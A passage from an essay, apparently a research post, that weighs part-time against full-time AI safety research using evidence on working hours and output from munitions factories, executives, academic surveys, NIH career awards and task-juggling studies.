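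The essay also contains a weak argument about luck. The researcher supposes that more time raises the chance of a discovery from 0.001% to 0.1%, and asks what difference this makes when both chances are so small. The difference may matter little to one person, but it matters a great deal to a field. If 600 people each have a 0.1% chance, there is a 45% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 0.6% if each has a 0.001% chance.

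The argument about boredom is better. Someone who tires of a subject after three years of full-time work puts in about 6,000 hours, while someone who enjoys 10 hours a week for 20 years puts in about 10,000. Working part-time only helps in this way if the person would otherwise have given up and the research is still useful that many years later.

For others, full-time work is impossible or would mean giving up too much in the rest of their lives. Most of the six academics in the article by English and colleagues reduced their hours to care for children. One became a professor before returning to full-time work. Another has been promoted twice while working mainly three days a week, though she still has no permanent post. *Q&A on working part-time in academia* (2023) features two British chemists who have worked part-time, one of whom won a major research prize in 2022.

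These careers show that part-time researchers can succeed, but their contracts may understate their hours. English and colleagues note that many academics work 50 hours a week or more on contracts for about 35. A 60% contract pays for 21 hours, but 60% of a 50-hour week is 30 hours, which is 86% of a contracted full-time week. The six found it "verging on impossible" to keep up with their work on a strict part-time schedule. Two returned to full-time work because of the workload, although one has since reduced her hours again. In *Factors that Influence Work Family Conflict for Women Faculty*, the part-time women worked an average of 41.9 hours a week.

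Slow promotion is not good evidence of poor research. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, a case study of one British university, included seven part-time researchers, all women. All seven said that other people's perceptions of part-time work had been the biggest long-term obstacle to their careers. Some described colleagues who assumed they were not serious about research.

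### Academics who contribute without joining the field

People can also contribute to AI safety without making it their job. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a forum post by a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much relevant work academics were already doing. It started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then estimated what share of their work was relevant:

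relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that addresses short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

None of these numbers is known with confidence, but an invented example shows how the estimate works. If C is 95%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is about 0.7%, equivalent to about 610 of 90,000 academics. The student then assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of about 120 dedicated researchers. At the time, the student counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, since late 2018, and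 believed that 37 of them worked full-time, so even a tiny relevant share of academics could match the dedicated field.

The result depends heavily on the discount. One commenter thought that not knowing about the risks from advanced AI might make an academic's work anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful. In the invented example, the academics' work would then equal that of 550 dedicated researchers at the lowest discount and 12 at the highest. Another commenter argued that alignment needs focused attention and guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work by value, which would imply a discount well above 80%. This commenter added that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that the student considered more significant.

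The student later wrote that the numbers were probably wrong but the argument was sound. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since the dedicated field has grown to about 600 technical staff. It is also only indirect evidence about part-time research, because most of these academics were not trying to solve the problem. A professor who deliberately spends one day a week on AI safety has less time than a full-time researcher, but that time doesn't need to be discounted for lack of focus in the way these academics' work does.

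### How part-time research fails

A software engineer who commented on Byrnes's post had tried nearly what Byrnes recommends. The engineer worked at a start-up, had regular discussions with an alignment researcher, and set out to write a short article extending an existing paper. The article never appeared. The job left little time and even less energy, and the existing paper turned out not to be central to AI safety. The engineer expected another year at the same rate to produce "almost no value", so they negotiated a raise, saved money, and planned to quit and do research full-time without funding. They still advised others to try research as a hobby first, but not to treat failure as proof that they would also fail at it full-time.

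Finding a supervisor can be just as hard. The biophysics researcher wrote to about 50 potential supervisors, one every couple of weeks for about two years, before one responded seriously. The researcher thinks the others declined because part-time students take up a lot of time, computing resources require money and paperwork, and a finance job on a CV raises doubts about commitment. Explaining a method takes a supervisor about as long whether the student will use it one day a week or five. Many AI safety projects need no laboratory, and some newcomers can join part-time training programmes, but experienced mentors are still scarce.

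A side project can also go on for years without clearly failing. Someone who read a draft of Byrnes's post warned that people excuse a lack of success when they weren't trying very hard, and knew several who had put huge amounts of time into projects that were going nowhere. The reader suspected that a serious full-time attempt would have led them to give up and try something else. Byrnes replied that they should just stop, since the freedom to start again is one of the main attractions of a hobby. That is sensible advice, but they would still need a way to notice that it was time to stop.

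Working full-time can make it easier to try several projects and drop the weak ones early. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) describes using a sabbatical to try independent projects in several areas, abandoning some quickly and publishing the findings. By contrast, in *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a former software developer reports spending 453 hours on one risky project over 10 to 12 months, or about 10 hours a week. A full-time researcher could have reached the same point in 11 weeks. The project led to a workshop paper, but the developer thinks the team should have stopped months earlier. The developer achieved more with about three weeks' work on a small test of AI systems for a British government bounty scheme.

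The developer recommends starting with projects of one or two months. At 10 hours a week, one month of full-time work takes about four months, so part-time researchers need to choose even smaller projects and decide in advance when they will stop.

### Why most of the hobbyists went full-time

Byrnes says it is no coincidence that he and several of his other examples turned their hobbies into jobs about as soon as they could. These include Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell after researching charities with colleagues at a hedge fund. Byrnes also names David Denkenberger, an engineering professor who began studying in his free time how to feed people during a nuclear winter and now leads an organisation that works on the problem. But Denkenberger replied that he was still a volunteer there.

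These moves don't show that returns to hours are increasing. Even with diminishing returns, going full-time makes sense if the extra hours of research are worth more than the day job and someone will pay for them. A person who produces 40% of their full-time value in 10 hours a week could still be right to go full-time for the other 60%.

They do weaken the case for staying part-time once someone has found a good problem. A funder who supports the chosen direction gives the researcher more time for it, without the compromise that made a hobby the more attractive option. Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute have funded Byrnes since August 2022, and he still works on the problem he was blogging about in 2019. He published nearly 20 forum posts in the first eight months of 2026, which would be hard to do in the evenings after another job.

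Byrnes therefore advised students to consider taking a pleasant job with reasonable hours, working out a plan for AI safety in their free time, and applying for funding if they came up with one. He admits that in some ways this is "a terrible plan". It is most attractive to people who have an unusual idea that no funder would support yet and enough energy left after work to develop it. Someone who already has an offer of full-time funding for a problem they believe in has much less reason to wait.

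## Working hours and total output

The cases for full-time and part-time research both depend on how output changes as people work longer hours. Economists have studied this in munitions factories, call centres and pharmacies, where output is easy to count. These jobs have little in common with research, but the results give some idea of how soon fatigue sets in and how much it reduces output.

### Munitions workers in the First World War

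The best-known data on hours and output come from British munitions factories in 1916, when many people worked more than 60 hours a week. To find out whether such long hours produced more shells, a government committee's investigators collected hours and output from the factories' wage records. Pencavel (2014) reanalysed these figures with modern methods in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

The main data set has 122 observations on four groups of workers at one large factory. Each observation gives a group's average hours and output for one week. The largest group was 100 women who shaped the bodies of fuses on lathes. Hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week and averaged 51. They varied with the army's demand for shells, and with holidays, illness and shortages of materials.

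Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49 hours, 10% more hours brought less than 2% more output. Total output peaked at about 63 hours, and people who worked 70 hours produced about as much as people who worked 56.

Both turning points are approximate. Pencavel chose 49 because it fitted the data better than other values and because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war. In other versions of the curve, output peaks at 64 to 68 hours, but few of the observations are from weeks that long. Pencavel concludes more cautiously that output hardly changes as hours rise above 60. The true effect of fatigue may be larger, because the data leave out people who were off work because long hours had made them ill.

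For the same weekly hours, output was also about 10% lower when people worked on Sunday instead of resting. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) argues that a long week also harms work in the following weeks, because people start them without having recovered. People who do unpaid research at weekends on top of a full-time job may therefore be giving up rest that both their job and their research depend on.

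Two smaller data sets show less fatigue. One covers 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings to length. Half of them averaged 38 hours a week or less, and output rose roughly in proportion to hours from 25 to 63 hours a week. The other records the hourly output of teams of women over a shift with 10.5 hours of work. Pencavel's estimates imply that a typical team finished about 215 shells in the first hour, 230 in the fifth and 180 in the last. But the first five hours, 48% of the shift, produced only about 50% of its output, because the slow start offset much of the later tiredness.

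### Chief executives

Chief executives have more control over their tasks than factory workers do, which makes them more like researchers. *Managing the Family Firm* (Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues, 2018) measured the hours of 1,114 chief executives. Those from the family that owned the company worked 9% fewer hours than hired professionals, and this accounted for 18% of the performance gap between companies run by family members and those run by professionals.

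Lynette Bye, who coaches people in the effective altruism movement, discusses the same data in an evidence review, *How Long Can People Usefully Work?* The executives averaged 52 hours a week, according to phone calls with their personal assistants about how they spent their days. Working 10% longer was associated with 3.3% higher company productivity, which corresponds to a b of about 0.33 in the formula for the share of value captured, s^b. If that held at any number of hours, a half-time executive would capture about 80% of full-time value, and one working one day a week would capture 59%.

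These figures are probably much too high, mainly because they describe the company's output rather than the executive's own contribution. If a company would keep two-thirds of its productivity with nobody in charge, the executive contributes the other third. A 3.3% rise in the company's output is then a 10% rise in the executive's contribution, in proportion to the increase in hours. If the executive contributes only a tenth, the same 3.3% is a 33% rise in their contribution, which would mean steeply increasing returns.

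The slope may also be steeper at short hours. Bye plotted the raw data and found that sales levelled off shortly after 40 hours a week, but warns that this comes from eyeballing one graph. If the pattern is real, the 3.3% is an average of a nearly flat slope above 40 hours and a steeper one below, and sales would fall by more under a half-time executive than the average suggests. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since a successful company may give its chief executive more to do.

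### The four-hour limit

Bye's review traces the popular four-hour limit on deep concentration to *Deep Work*, in which the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that beginners can manage about an hour of intense concentration a day and experts up to four. Newport relies on a 1993 paper by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer about deliberate practice, which is effortful training to build a skill. Elizabeth Van Nostrand checked the studies behind that paper and called many of them "criminally small". Most used a single monotonous task, such as responding to patterns of light or memorising digits. She saw no reason to accept either the paper's figure of 3.5 hours of practice a day or the popular claim about four hours of good work.

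There is better evidence that people learn more per hour in short sessions. In one study, postmen who practised typing for an hour a day needed 35 hours on average to learn the keyboard. Those who practised for two hours twice a day needed 50 hours, but they finished in 12 days rather than 35. In an army study, students who practised telegraphy for four hours a day learned as much as those who practised for seven. The four-hour group spent the rest of the day learning other subjects, so the limit on useful practice may apply to each subject separately. Someone who does research after a day of different work may therefore be less tired of it than you would expect from their total hours.

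Bye also tried writing for one, four and eight hours a day, with two days at each length. A four-hour day produced 2.2 times as many words as a one-hour day, and an eight-hour day produced 3.5 times as many. The second four hours added about 60% as much as the first four. The test covered only six days of one person's writing, and Bye's expectation that longer days would be less productive per hour may have affected the result. But productive people often tell Bye that they work in a similar way, spending three to five hours a day on their hardest task and several more on easier ones.

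If researchers work like this, a part-time researcher who works five four-hour mornings could keep nearly all of their hardest thinking, while one who works two and a half full days would keep only half of it.

### Part-time staff in firms

Evidence from firms points the other way. *The Impact of Part-Time Work on Firm Productivity* (Devicienti, Grinza and Vannoni, 2018) combines the accounts of Italian companies with surveys from 2005, 2007 and 2010, and estimates that a 10% increase in the share of part-time staff lowers a firm's productivity by 1.45%. The loss came from part-timers who worked shorter days, while those who worked fewer full days had virtually no effect. This fits the idea that people spend some time each working day getting started and catching up with colleagues, however short the day is.

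The loss was larger where firms had introduced part-time work because staff asked for it, which is presumably how many researchers come to work part-time. It was smaller where contracts gave the employer more flexibility over part-time hours. For a researcher in a close-knit team, full days that overlap with colleagues' are probably better than short ones, while someone who mostly thinks and writes alone has more reason to choose mornings.

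Part-time staff seemed to make Dutch pharmacies more productive. *Is Part-Time Employment Beneficial for Firm Productivity?* (Künn-Nelen, de Grip and Fouarge, 2013) found that a 10% increase in the part-time share was associated with 4.8% higher productivity. According to an early version of the paper (Nelen, De Grip and Fouarge, 2010), the study covered 224 pharmacies and measured output by the number of prescription items each delivered in 2007. All the pharmacy assistants had the same qualification, and part-time meant less than 24 hours a week. The study counted staff in full-time equivalents, so a pharmacy didn't look more productive just because it employed more people for fewer hours each.

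Scheduling mostly explains this. The pharmacies opened for about 50 hours a week, but a full-time assistant worked 36, and part-timers could fill the gap. They also let managers put more people behind the counter at busy times. Most research groups have no opening hours or queues of customers, so they have little to gain from this. Even firms that do may benefit only up to a point. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports that part-time contracts have a positive effect on output per hour, but that the effect seems to weaken once more than 30% of employees have them.

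Two studies of Belgian firms reached opposite results on whether part-time work raises productivity. Garnero, Kampelmann and Rycx (2013), in *Part-time Work, Wages and Productivity*, found that it did, but that the gain came from men who worked more than 25 hours a week. These men had often reduced their hours for training or under a collective agreement. The second study, which Devicienti and colleagues summarise, used similar data for overlapping years. It found that a 10% increase in the share of work done by part-timers lowered productivity by 1.3% if they worked short part-time hours and by 0.7% if they worked longer ones. In both studies, long part-time work looks better for productivity than short part-time work.

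The economist Claudia Goldin argues that the relationship between pay and hours differs across jobs because some workers can take over from each other more easily than others. A pharmacist can look up a customer's records and take over from a colleague, so pay in pharmacy is close to proportional to hours. In much of law, finance and corporate management, clients want the person who knows their case, and employers pay disproportionately more to people who work long hours. A research engineer who runs standard tests on AI models is more like the pharmacist, while a researcher who hasn't written down much of what they know about a project is more like the lawyer.

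### Four-day weeks

Trials of the four-day week are the closest match to the choice many full-time researchers face, but they include little direct measurement of output. *Major 4-day workweek study...* (Royle, 2026) describes a 2023 report by 4 Day Week Global, a non-profit that campaigns for shorter weeks. Companies in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland gave their staff a paid day off each week and left their workload unchanged. Average hours fell from about 38 a week to 34 within six months, and to 33 for those who continued for a year. The report found no loss of output or productivity, and revenue rose by 15% over the trial.

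The revenue figure is weak evidence, because revenue can also rise with prices or market growth. The companies chose to take part, and those that expected a shorter week to go badly had little reason to volunteer. Their hours also fell by only 13%, from 38 to 33, while a researcher who gives up one day of a five-day week works 20% less.

A six-month trial of a four-day week, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, compared 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries with employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours. Burnout, job satisfaction and health improved in the organisations with a four-day week but not in the comparison companies. These results come from employees' own reports. Employees also said they were better able to do their work, but that is not a measure of how much they did.

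The companies in the 4 Day Week Global report shortened everyone's week and made time for this by cutting meetings and other inefficiencies. A researcher who moves to four days alone still has to attend their colleagues' meetings, so an AI safety organisation that wants the same results would probably have to change the whole team's schedule.

### Below 40 hours

Much of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from people who work 40 hours a week or more. It gives someone who works 60 hours a good reason to cut back, but it is much less informative about going from 40 hours to 20. The munitions data suggest that output falls roughly in proportion to hours in that range. But only about a dozen of the 122 observations were for weeks shorter than 38.5 hours. The workers had not settled into part-time jobs, and many of those weeks were short because of a holiday, illness or a lack of materials.

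Collewet and Sauermann's study of 332 call-centre agents is better evidence on short weeks, because the agents averaged 18 hours a week on calls and 23 at the workplace. When an agent's weekly time on calls rose by 10%, they answered about 9% more calls. This slowdown came from agents in their first year, and experienced agents showed no sign of fatigue from longer weeks. Longer hours also went with slightly better service, as fewer customers had to call back, which made up for some of the lost speed.

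An older study in Bye's review found that cutting factory shifts from eight hours to four raised output per hour by 11.5%. The table converts the results of this study and of Bye's writing experiment into the share of output someone would keep after halving their hours.

| Evidence | Value of b | Output at half the hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pencavel: munitions workers, weeks under 49 hours | 1.00 | 50% |
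| Pencavel: 43 women cutting shell forgings | 0.90 | 54% |
| Collewet and Sauermann: weekly time on calls | 0.92 | 53% |
| Collewet and Sauermann: weekly time at the workplace | 0.98 | 51% |
| Factory shifts of eight and four hours | 0.84 | 56% |
| Bye's writing days of eight and four hours | 0.67 | 63% |

Most of these estimates are close to half, though none is precise. The statistical uncertainty in the first row alone gives a range of 44% to 56%. The estimates are also less favourable to part-time work than some economists expected. In 1962 Edward Denison guessed that people on a 40-hour week who cut their hours by 10% would lose only 6% of their output. Applied to half-time work, his guess implies that people would produce 66% of their full-time output.

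The workers in these studies mostly could not choose which tasks to drop, so the estimates leave out any gain from prioritising. Most of the estimates also leave out fixed overheads. Pencavel's hours exclude setting up and cleaning up, and the time on calls excludes training and breaks.

To add an overhead back in, suppose a researcher has 10 hours of reading and meetings every week, and the value of their remaining hours follows a curve with b at 0.9, as for the women cutting shell forgings. Half-time work would then produce 37% of full-time value, and a four-day week 76%. Half-time work would produce half the value only if the overhead were less than three hours a week.

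## Research time, divided attention and scientific output

Surveys of academics record both working hours and publications, so they are a closer match for AI safety research than studies of factories or call centres. They show that the most productive academics work longer hours than their colleagues, but not how much of the extra output comes from the extra hours. Studies of grants that protect research time, and of people who divide their attention between projects, provide a little evidence on this.

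### The most productive academics

In *The European research elite*, Kwiek (2015) used surveys of 17,211 academics in 11 European countries, about 13,900 of whom did research. He ranked the researchers within each country and field by the number of articles and book chapters they reported publishing in the previous three years, and compared the top tenth with the rest. The top tenth wrote 46% of the journal articles.

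Among full-time university staff, the top performers worked longer than their colleagues in every country, by 6.2 hours a week on average. They did not always spend the extra time on research. The table shows how many more hours a week they worked than the rest. Differences that could easily be due to chance are in brackets.

| Country | Research | Administration | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | (−1.0) | 3.9 | 4.8 |
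| Finland | (0.2) | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Germany | 4.8 | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| Ireland | 5.8 | (0.8) | 4.8 |
| Italy | 1.8 | (0.5) | 2.2 |
| Netherlands | 3.2 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Norway | (1.9) | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| Poland | 4.6 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Portugal | 4.6 | (1.1) | 5.9 |
| Switzerland | −2.9 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| United Kingdom | 8.3 | (0.2) | 7.3 |

The top performers did clearly more research than their colleagues in seven countries and clearly less in one, Switzerland. They also did more administration in seven countries. Administration doesn't produce papers, so it is more likely that both come with seniority. In Britain, 40% of the top performers were professors, compared with 8% of the rest.

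Even the largest difference in research time explains only a small part of the difference in output. British top performers spent 49% more time on research than their colleagues but wrote more than five times as many articles, about 20 each in three years compared with fewer than four. Hours alone could produce that gap only if b were above 4. The highest value that Erosa and colleagues considered plausible for any occupation was 1.9, at which 49% more hours would roughly double output. The rest must come from other differences, including luck, since anyone who had an unusually good three years was more likely to be in the top tenth.

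Kwiek describes two older theories of those differences. One, known as the "sacred spark", is that some scientists have more ability and drive. They would work longer and produce more per hour, so a comparison of hours and papers would overstate the effect of the hours. The other theory is that advantage accumulates, because early success brings posts, grants and assistants, which lead to more success. In that case, research time is partly a result of earlier papers.

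### Part-time academics in the same survey

Kwiek's data also allow a rough comparison of part-time and full-time academics. In Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, between 29% and 44% of the academics surveyed worked part-time. Combining the size of each group with its share of full-time staff gives the approximate chance that a researcher was in the top tenth:

| Country | Full-time researchers | Part-time researchers |
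|---|---|---|
| Austria | 14% | 6% |
| Germany | 14% | 3.5% |
| Netherlands | 15% | 5% |
| Switzerland | 15% | 6.5% |

These figures exaggerate the gap in typical output between part-time and full-time researchers, because a difference in typical output has a larger proportional effect on the share of researchers above a high cut-off. For the same reason, working fewer hours reduces the chance of a breakthrough by more than it reduces average output. Suppose output follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. If 14% of full-time researchers are above the cut-off, and part-time researchers typically produce half as much, only about 4% of part-time researchers will be above it. Assuming this distribution, the table implies that part-time researchers typically published between a half and two-thirds as much as full-time ones.

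That is roughly what you would expect if output were proportional to hours, but the survey does not report how many hours the part-time staff worked. Many of them were probably junior and would have published less even on full-time contracts. In Germany and Switzerland, the top performers were on average about eight years older than the rest.

Kwiek also estimated the odds of being a top performer while holding rank, age, research hours and many other factors constant. Across all 11 countries combined, a full-time contract raised the odds by 45%, though this was only just statistically significant. Each extra hour of research a week raised them by 1.7%. By these estimates, if a full-time academic who does 20 hours of research a week has a 10% chance of being a top performer, a similar academic on a part-time contract who does 10 hours would have a chance of about 6%. The lognormal calculation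 would put that chance at about 2% if halving research time also halved output.

The calculation is probably too favourable to part-time researchers. It assumes that a part-time academic has the same rank, international collaborations and editorial posts as a full-time one, and all of these take time to acquire.

### Output per year and output per hour

Many academics with full-time jobs are part-time researchers, because teaching, administration or patients take up the rest of the week. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, surveyed 4,357 professors at about 150 American universities with large research budgets. The professors expected to work about 50 hours a week on average, but the share spent on research varied widely. Administrative duties often rose sharply when a professor got tenure, which explains much of the fall in research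 hours afterwards.

Myers and colleagues calculated output per year and per hour of research for the professors whose publications they could trace. The two measures had a correlation of 0.69, so yearly output is a fairly good guide to hourly output, but a poor one for some people. When they ranked the professors on both measures, about 40% had similar positions in the two rankings, another 35% had positions somewhat further apart, and the remaining quarter differed more. Yearly output understated hourly productivity most for people in adjunct and other posts that don't lead to permanent jobs, presumably because they had the least time for research.

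Suppose professor A does 30 hours of research a week and publishes six papers a year, while professor B does 10 hours and publishes three. B publishes 50% more per hour. One simple explanation is that B is the better researcher and would publish nine papers a year with A's hours. Another is that the two are equally good but output rises less than proportionally with hours (b is about 0.63), in which case B would publish only six.

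The figures are consistent with both explanations, but a funder may not need to know which is right. The marginal value of an hour is b times its average value, so if b is the same for both professors, B's next hour is worth 50% more than A's under either explanation. A safety organisation that can pay for ten hours of someone's week may therefore do better with a busy lecturer than with a full-time researcher, even though the lecturer's shorter publication list would make them look like the weaker candidate.

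However, the hourly figures have a weakness because they compare publication records going back to 2003 with the hours professors expected to work over the next five years. Someone who had just become head of a department would have a long list of papers and few research hours ahead, and so would seem extraordinarily productive per hour. Myers and colleagues say that none of their results shows cause and effect. The survey is a good reason not to judge part-time researchers by yearly output, but it doesn't show that working fewer hours makes anyone more productive.

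### Better ways to measure the effect of time

A better study would use a change in research time that is unrelated to the researcher's ability. For example, a university might cut teaching in one department and not in another, or a funder might pay for substitute teachers for researchers chosen by lottery. Parental leave is less useful because a new baby affects sleep and energy as well as hours.

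De Philippis (2021) studied a university that gave its academics stronger incentives to do research. Professors moved effort from teaching to research, so they had some choice over how they spent their time. But weaker researchers also became more likely to leave. Their departures would raise average research output even if nobody who stayed became more productive, so a study of research time has to follow individuals rather than whole universities. Besides changing hours, incentives may lead people to choose safer topics or split their results into more papers.

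Grants that pay for research time offer another way to measure its effect. Applicants who just missed a grant are probably similar to those who just won one, so later differences between them are more likely to come from the grant. Nikaj (2018) took this approach with people who applied for National Institutes of Health (NIH) individual career development awards from 1990 to 2009, and also matched winners with similar applicants who did not win.

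### Grants that protect research time

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives career development grants known as K awards, mostly to early-career researchers who work with a mentor. Recipients must normally have a full-time job and spend at least 75% of it on research and training. NIH designed the rule to protect the researcher's time, according to its *Determining Full-Time Professional Effort for Career Awards* (2004).

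NIH's *12.3.6 Level of Effort* allows several exceptions:

- Surgeons and some other specialists may be able to spend as little as 50% of their time on the award.
- Researchers with family or health reasons, such as parental leave or a disability, can ask to go down to 50% for up to a year. They have to say that they intend to return to 75% as soon as possible, and may ask for a longer award to make up the time. A job opportunity or clinical work is not an acceptable reason.
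- Established researchers on awards without a mentor usually need to commit only 25% to 50%.

Researchers in the last two years of a mentored award can reduce their time on it to 50% if they win another research grant. But NIH's *Clarifying Percent Effort and Support for Career Development (K) Award Recipients* (2026) explains that work on the new grant replaces the lost time, so at least 75% of their job is still research.

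The rules suggest that NIH thinks half-time research is enough for someone who already has the skills, but usually too little for someone still learning. This fits the argument that part-time researchers are at a disadvantage because they gain experience more slowly. But this is only a funder's judgement, and hospitals earn money when researchers see patients instead of doing research, a problem that AI safety mostly lacks.

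Nikaj and Lund (2019), in *The impact of individual mentored career development (K) awards*, compared applicants who won a K award with applicants who didn't. According to *Trends in NIH-supported career development funding*, the winners were 24.1% more likely to go on to win a major NIH research grant. For example, if 40% of the unsuccessful applicants later won such a grant, about 50% of the K award winners would have.

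It is hard to say how much of this comes from the research time, because a K award also provides a mentor, research money and a credential that impresses later review committees. NIH's postdoctoral fellowships have some of the same advantages, but they go to people who mostly do research full-time already. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) found in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* that these fellowships also raised the chance of later NIH funding, by 6 to 8 percentage points. So an award can help a career without adding many research hours.

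*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* covers a Harvard programme that includes a university-run version of the K award. It reports that 72% of the people the programme funded later received NIH money, compared with 58% of rejected applicants. But the two groups published almost the same number of papers, 2.94 and 2.77 a year. The groups were small and output varied a lot from person to person, so the data are consistent with funded people publishing anywhere from about 14% fewer papers to 27% more.

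If protected time had a large effect on output, we would expect a bigger difference between winners and rejected applicants, particularly as the programme presumably chose the stronger applicants. But the rejected applicants may have found research time elsewhere, and the winners may have written better papers rather than more of them. The result is mildly encouraging for half-time researchers, since it gives no sign that people without protected time fall far behind.

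Surgeons are the closest NIH comes to a group of half-time award holders, but their apparently worse results provide very little evidence about half-time research. *Trends in Specialty Training and National Institutes of Health Funding Among Surgeon-Scientists* found that 35% of 296 surgeons who had finished a K award held an R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent project, or an equivalent in 2022. *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding* found that between 45% and 48% of people with the three main types of K award later won an R01. The second figure includes people whose R01 had already ended, so it would be higher even if surgeons were just as successful.

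### A survey of surgeons

Marincola Smith, Martinez and colleagues asked 444 academic surgeons in the United States how much research time their contracts protected (*Factors Impacting Academic Productivity and Satisfaction of Surgeon-scientists*, 2024). Nearly half had some. Among surgeons at the same career stage, those with protected time had published about twice as many papers as those without. Each extra 10% of protected time was associated with 22% more papers overall, but only 10% more as first or senior author.

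By these figures, a surgeon with 20% protected time would have published 67% as many papers as one with 40%, and 83% as many first- or senior-author papers. Both percentages are well above half, but they don't necessarily favour part-time research, because a surgeon with half the protected time may spend more than half as much time on research. Surgeons with no protected time also publish, often by working in the evenings.

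The result also depends on how much protected time a surgeon starts with. The statistical model multiplies output by the same factor for every extra 10 percentage points, so a surgeon who went from 100% to 50% would publish only 37% as many papers. The survey therefore can't show whether b is above or below 1. It also can't show that protected time came before the papers, because the surgeons counted all their papers since training but reported their current contracts. A surgeon with many papers is in a good position to negotiate for research time. The difference between the two kinds of paper may mean that protected time helps people join colleagues' projects more than it helps them lead their own.

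### Working on several things at once

Someone who does research half-time usually has another job, so they divide their attention as well as their hours. Economists have studied this kind of division as "task juggling".

Suppose a researcher has two projects that each need a month of full-time work. If the researcher does them in sequence, they finish at the end of months 1 and 2. If the researcher switches between them every day, both finish near the end of month 2, so the first is almost a month late and the second is no earlier. *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2012) gives the same example with two ten-day projects, which finish after an average of 15 days in sequence and 19.5 days in parallel. With n one-month projects, the average is (n + 1) / 2 months in sequence and about n months in parallel.

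In this example, juggling delays results without reducing how many projects the researcher finishes. Output does fall if new projects keep arriving and the researcher keeps starting them. Let c be the number of projects someone could finish in a year by starting only as many as they can handle, s the number they start, and f the number they finish. If they divide their time equally between all their open projects, and s is above c, Coviello and colleagues show that f is the solution below c of:

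f/c − ln(f/c) = s/c − ln(s/c)

For someone who could finish ten projects a year, this gives:

| Projects started each year | Projects finished each year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4.1 |

Someone who starts 15 projects a year has nearly nine unfinished after the first year, and the number keeps growing. They work as hard as before, but a growing share of their work goes into unfinished projects. The formula leaves out the time it takes to remember where you were, so it understates the harm of working on many projects at once. It also assumes that people never abandon a project or concentrate on one that is nearly done, so it describes an extreme case.

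Workers do seem to lose output when they juggle tasks. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) studied Italian judges who were assigned equal workloads. They found that judges who kept more trials open at once took longer to get through their cases, and concluded that juggling caused a substantial part of the delay.

Researchers persuaded six judges at a labour appeal court in Rome to give priority to the oldest case instead of the oldest hearing. *Multitasking, Multi-Armed Bandits and the Italian Judiciary* (2016) covers eight years of their work and estimates that their cases became 12% shorter, compared with those of 44 other judges. Appeals against their decisions also fell slightly, so they don't seem to have saved time by being careless. But six judges is a small group, and those who agreed to change may have been unusually keen to work faster.

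Judges' cases resemble one another more than research projects do, and most don't depend on a new idea. Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run or for colleagues to comment, and a second project can fill those gaps. Two projects may therefore be better than one, but there is still a strong argument against having six.

### What this means for a half-time researcher

A half-time researcher who takes projects one at a time can finish the first sooner than a full-time researcher who works on several at once. If each project needs 160 hours, a full-time researcher working on four at once finishes all of them near week 16. A half-time researcher finishes the first in week 8 and the second in week 16. The full-time researcher has then completed twice as many projects, but the half-time researcher had a first result two months earlier, which matters if that result would change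 what anyone does next.

People with two jobs can finish a research project sooner by working on it in one block. Someone who alternates between the jobs every week needs a whole year to finish a project that takes six months full-time. If they spend the first six months on research and the next six on the other job, they finish the project half a year earlier with the same number of hours of work. A lecturer who can put all their teaching in one term may be able to do this, but most employers won't let someone be away for six months.

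Full-time researchers don't necessarily have long periods of concentration either. Coviello and colleagues cite a study of software engineers in which three-quarters of the uninterrupted blocks of work on a single task lasted an hour or less. In another study, office workers spent about ten minutes on one piece of work before switching to another, usually because a colleague wanted something. A part-time researcher who keeps two days a week free of meetings could easily have more uninterrupted time than a full-time colleague, but one with two employers can be interrupted by people at both.

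Working slowly on a long project also leaves more time for something to go wrong before it is finished. Suppose a doctoral thesis takes four years full-time and eight years half-time, and each year 5% of the remaining students leave because of a new job, an illness or a change in their family. Then 81% of the full-time students finish, but only 66% of the half-time ones. A university that counted completions after seven years would find that none of the half-time students had finished, even though most of those still enrolled were on course to do so.

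The loss of output is much smaller than either comparison suggests. For each year of enrolment, the half-time students in this example would complete 45% as many theses as the full-time students, compared with 50% if nobody left. Students who leave may also have published useful work before leaving. A half-time researcher can reduce the loss further by dividing a long project into parts worth publishing separately.

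## How short deadlines and AI agents change the value of an hour

Some people expect AI to be able to do most research within a few years, which would leave little time for humans to work on making it safe. Many researchers also use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments with little help. The earlier arguments are mostly based on the assumption that researchers have long careers ahead and do all the work themselves, so the conclusions can change if time is short or good agents can do some of the work.

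### Three years instead of forty

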